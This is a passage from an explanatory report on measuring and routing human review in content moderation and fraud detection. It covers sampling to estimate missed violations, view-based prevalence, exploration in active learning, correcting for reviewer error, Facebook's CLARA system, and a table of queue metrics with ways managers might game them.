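A simple random sample of the same size would have contained about 20 violations, and its interval would have run from about 2,200 to 5,700 misses a day. The stratified sample narrows this to roughly 3,000 to 5,300, even if the violation rate in the lowest-scoring group is at its upper limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that group, where a single violation would have added 375 misses a day to the estimate. Sampling by score therefore works well if the model is mostly right about which items are safe, but it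 does little to detect a new kind of abuse that the model scores near zero.

These reviews use capacity that would otherwise go to the queue. If each takes as long as an ordinary review, the platform has 3,840 a day left for flagged posts instead of 4,200, and reviews 19% of them instead of 21%. If 30% of the flagged posts are violations, 360 reviews from the queue would find about 108 a day, compared with about seven for the stratified sample and fewer than one for the random sample. At 1.8 points of harm for each displaced review, sampling results in about 650 points of harm a day.

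Sampling by amount can tighten the upper bound on missed fraud. Suppose a bank releases a million payments a day, worth €200 million in total, and analysts check 300 at random and find no fraud. Up to 1% of the payments could still be fraudulent. If the largest 1% make up 40% of the money, as much as €80 million could be at risk. The bank can instead give every euro the same chance of selection, so that a €5,000 payment is 100 times as likely to be sampled as a €50 one. If analysts again find no fraud, the upper bound is about 1% of the money, or €2 million. But they will check very few small payments, which criminals use to stay out of the queue.

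### Estimating very rare violations

Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe a method for violations so rare that a day's sample may contain none. All six researchers worked at Facebook. A very large social network had used the method for about a year. The network collected roughly 1,000 human labels a day for each of hundreds of policy groups, some of which had one violation per 100,000 items.

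The simpler version of the method divides the score range into five to ten buckets of equal width. It estimates the violation rate in each bucket, multiplies it by the bucket's share of all items and adds the results. To avoid treating an empty sample as proof of a zero rate, it adds a small fraction of an imaginary violation and of an imaginary harmless item to each bucket:

rate in a bucket = (violations found + 1/K) / (items labeled + 2/K)

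where K is the number of buckets. With five buckets and no violations among 1,000 labels, the estimated rate is 0.02%. For low rates, the network reports an upper bound, set so that the true rate should exceed it only 2.5% of the time.

The network had previously used bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the labeled items and measures how much the results vary. If the original sample contains no violations, none of the new ones will either, so bootstrapping estimates a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

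Torabi and colleagues compared the methods on real scores with simulated labels. For a policy that three in 10,000 items violated, the new bounds held about as often as intended once the sample exceeded 20,000. Even with 30,000 labels, the average interval was four in 10,000 wide, which is more than the rate itself. The invented platform, at 360 labels a day, would need 83 days to collect that many. Facebook's experts considered 30 days the longest period in which they could still notice a major change. For a second policy, which 26 in 10,000 items violated, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

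The researchers also found that, among posts still up, the violation rate often dropped near the top of the score range, because the network had already removed the clearest violations there. A platform therefore can't sample only the highest-scoring posts that remain and assume that everything below them is cleaner.

### Prevalence measured by views

A count of missed posts gives a video with a million views the same weight as a comment that nobody read. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook explained in 2019 why it counts views instead:

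prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Facebook estimates this by sampling views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. The company compares the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Facebook gives four reasons why people see violating content: the company detects it only after people have seen it, it is waiting for review, a person or system makes the wrong decision about it, or nobody detects or reports it. Prevalence covers all four, so it includes harm from posts that reviewers eventually remove. But a single figure can't show which problem to fix, so a platform could also record the reason for each violating view in its sample. If most views happened while posts were waiting for review, more reviewers would help. If most were of posts that nobody had flagged, the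 platform would need a better model or a lower threshold.

Makhijani and colleagues cite a prevalence of 0.10–0.11% for hate speech on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, or about one view in a thousand. Meta still publishes prevalence figures, including one for nudity and sexual activity in its 2026 enforcement report.

An overall prevalence figure can hide a serious problem in one language. If 1% of views are of posts in Urdu and prevalence there doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%, the overall figure rises only from 0.100% to 0.101%. A platform therefore needs separate samples by language. For severe harms, it also needs to sample posts rather than views, because a threat to one person accounts for very few views.

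### Exploration as part of routing

The platform can measure what the model misses by reviewing a random sample of cases. It can also choose some cases for review because the results would help train the model, and researchers call this exploration.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, a model updated on the results of these investigations could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, no matter how many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability, appeared to solve the problem. Under this method, a claim at 0.40 is 20 times as likely to be investigated as one at 0.02. They conjecture that such learning should succeed under certain conditions, but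 they do not prove it.

Full randomisation finds fewer frauds than investigating the riskiest claims. Suppose an insurer can investigate 50 of 1,000 claims, where 50 claims have a fraud probability of 0.40 and the other 950 have a probability of 0.02. Investigating the 50 riskiest claims finds 20 frauds on average, while selecting claims at random in proportion to their fraud probability finds about 11.

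Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, set aside only part of the review budget. Active learning means choosing which cases people label to improve the model. They worked with the payment company Worldline and used 12 million card transactions, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. Investigators could check 100 alerts a day, so choosing them all at random would have found about one fraud every five days.

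Each day, the system retrains its model and scores the new transactions. It then sends investigators k alerts, made up of the k − q riskiest transactions and q others chosen to help the model learn. It adds the investigators' answers to the training data for the next day. With k = 100 and q = 5, for example, these exploratory alerts take five places that would otherwise go to the next-riskiest transactions.

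The system can also add transactions to the training data as genuine without investigation. Among 1,000 chosen at random, only about two would be mislabeled frauds. This gives the model examples of genuine payments, but it can't reveal a new kind of fraud.

Which transactions to explore depends on what has changed. Carcillo and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that labelling the model's most uncertain cases helps it adapt to changes near the boundary between fraud and honest payments. Random selection is better at revealing changes far from that boundary, where the model is confidently wrong.

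Lykouris and Weng built exploration into their queue-aware method for content moderation. The learning version, OLBACID, keeps a range of plausible values for the average harm of each type of post. If the range extends far enough on both sides of zero, it is unclear whether to remove such posts or leave them up, so OLBACID sends one at a time to a special queue that reviewers handle first.

A simulation compared OLBACID with a simpler method that also favors admitting types of post it is uncertain about to human review, but has no special queue. The simulation ran for 100,000 periods with two types of post, texts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos were harmful. Only texts arrived during the first 5,000 periods, and people viewed texts for ten times as long as videos. Under the simpler method, the text queue was always longer and reviewers always worked on it, so they saw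 none of the roughly 38,000 videos. With no labels for the videos, the software estimated their average harm at zero and left them all up.

With the special queue, the software learned early that most videos were harmful. By Lykouris and Weng's formula, learning this takes roughly a hundred labels, which is few compared with 38,000 videos. The special queue's advantage over the simpler method was small if the videos disappeared quickly. It shrank again as their viewing time approached that of texts, because the simpler method then began to review videos too.

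The simulation also held the average harm of each type of post constant. If that average changes, nothing prompts a model that is already confident about a type to request more labels, so a platform still needs some random reviews that don't depend on the model's confidence.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewer mistakes can ruin an estimate of rare violations. If p is the true violation rate, s the share of violations that reviewers recognise and f the share of harmless posts they wrongly call violations, then

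observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 0.2% of unflagged posts break the rules. Reviewers recognise 90% of these and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless posts as violations. The observed violation rate is then 1.18%, almost six times the true rate, because most of the posts marked as violations are harmless.

Anyone who knows s and f can reverse the formula:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives 0.2% again. But if the platform estimates f at 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the corrected rate is 0.31%, so small errors in measuring reviewers' accuracy still matter. The platform can also have a second person check every apparent violation in the sample. This adds only about four reviews for every 360. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the observed rate falls to about 0.17%.

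One way companies can measure s and f is double review, in which two people decide the same case without seeing each other's answers. Companies double-review only a sample because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, having all n analysts on a team review every case would divide the team's capacity by n. When violations are rare, high agreement can be due to chance. Two reviewers who each mark a random 2% of posts as violations agree 96% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistake, as Meta's two Urdu-speaking reviewers did.

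Planted cases have answers that experts settled in advance, and reviewers don't know which cases are planted. If each of the platform's forty reviewers gets five a day, planted cases take up 200 reviews daily, and each reviewer decides 100 of them in 20 working days. With 100 cases, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six points, so a manager shouldn't conclude that a reviewer at 14% is worse than one at 10%. Planted cases must also be as hard as ordinary ones, and their answers must reflect the current policy.

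Counting reversals on appeal requires no extra reviews, but it gives only a minimum error rate, as it did for YouTube in 2020, because it misses wrongful removals that nobody appealed. A platform should also review a random sample of unappealed removals. Some reversals rest on facts that the first reviewer didn't have.

Leitão and colleagues note that some comparison of fraud analysts is possible even when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose Ana and Ben get similar payments and each declines 10%. If 0.2% of the payments Ana releases prove fraudulent, compared with 0.4% of Ben's, Ana is choosing better, although nobody knows how many of the declined payments were honest.

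### Facebook's CLARA method

Facebook (2020) described a system called CLARA that estimates reviewers' accuracy and the prevalence of violations together. It takes items with labels from several reviewers and, where available, model scores. For each reviewer, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer when an item is a violation and when it is harmless. It also estimates the correct label of every item.

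CLARA estimates the correct labels and the reviewers' accuracy together, because knowing either would make the other easier to estimate. It repeatedly draws plausible values for each based on the current values of the other, and the spread of these draws gives the uncertainty.

This can be better than a majority vote. Suppose 30% of the posts in a queue are violations. Ana recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, while Ben's figures are 60% and 20%. If Ana calls a post a violation and Ben calls it harmless, a vote is tied, but the odds of a violation are (0.3/0.7) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.80), or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. If the platform requires 90% confidence, it asks a third reviewer.

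Facebook said that asking for extra reviews only when confidence was low saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. In *CLARA*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) reported that the system's estimates of violation rates were unbiased, even when reviewer quality changed. Both results come from the company's own tests, and the published curve comparing cost with accuracy used simulated mistakes. CLARA also infers the correct answers mostly from reviewers' decisions, so if nearly all of them misread a policy the same way, it will tend to treat their mistake as correct.

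In the 2020 version, each reviewer's error rates were the same for easy and hard cases. Meta's *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes* describes a later model in which accuracy and prevalence vary with the classifier's score. A smaller company could start with the simpler method in *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), which can use any trained classifier to estimate a consensus label for each item, the confidence in that label and a rating for each reviewer.

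### Measures for judging a queue

The invented platform reviews 3,840 flagged posts a day. If 30% of these are violations, reviewers find about 1,150. Another 4,850 flagged violations go unreviewed, and the models fail to flag an estimated 3,600 more, based on the sample. Reviewers therefore find about 12% of all violations outside the mandatory cases, a share that can't be calculated from the 30% hit rate alone. Weighting each post by its harm would probably raise the 12%, because the queue puts the most harmful posts first.

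A platform should read its measures together, because a manager can improve one by making another worse. For example, raising the threshold reduces the number of flagged cases that expire, but it also moves cases into the unflagged population and increases the estimated misses there.

| Measure | What to calculate | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of harm | Harm in the cases people review in time, as a share of all estimated harm | Give low severity weights to the kinds of case that nobody reviews |
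| Expiry | Share of cases that leave the queue without a decision | Raise the threshold, or record expired cases as "closed" |
| Turnaround by risk tier and language | Typical and longest waits, including cases still waiting | Decide new, easy cases first, or restart the clock when a case changes queue |
| Estimated misses | Weighted result of a random sample below the threshold, with its interval | Sample too few cases and announce that reviewers found no violations |
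| Reviewer error | Missed violations and wrongful decisions, from planted cases and blind double review | Plant easy cases, or show the second reviewer the first decision |
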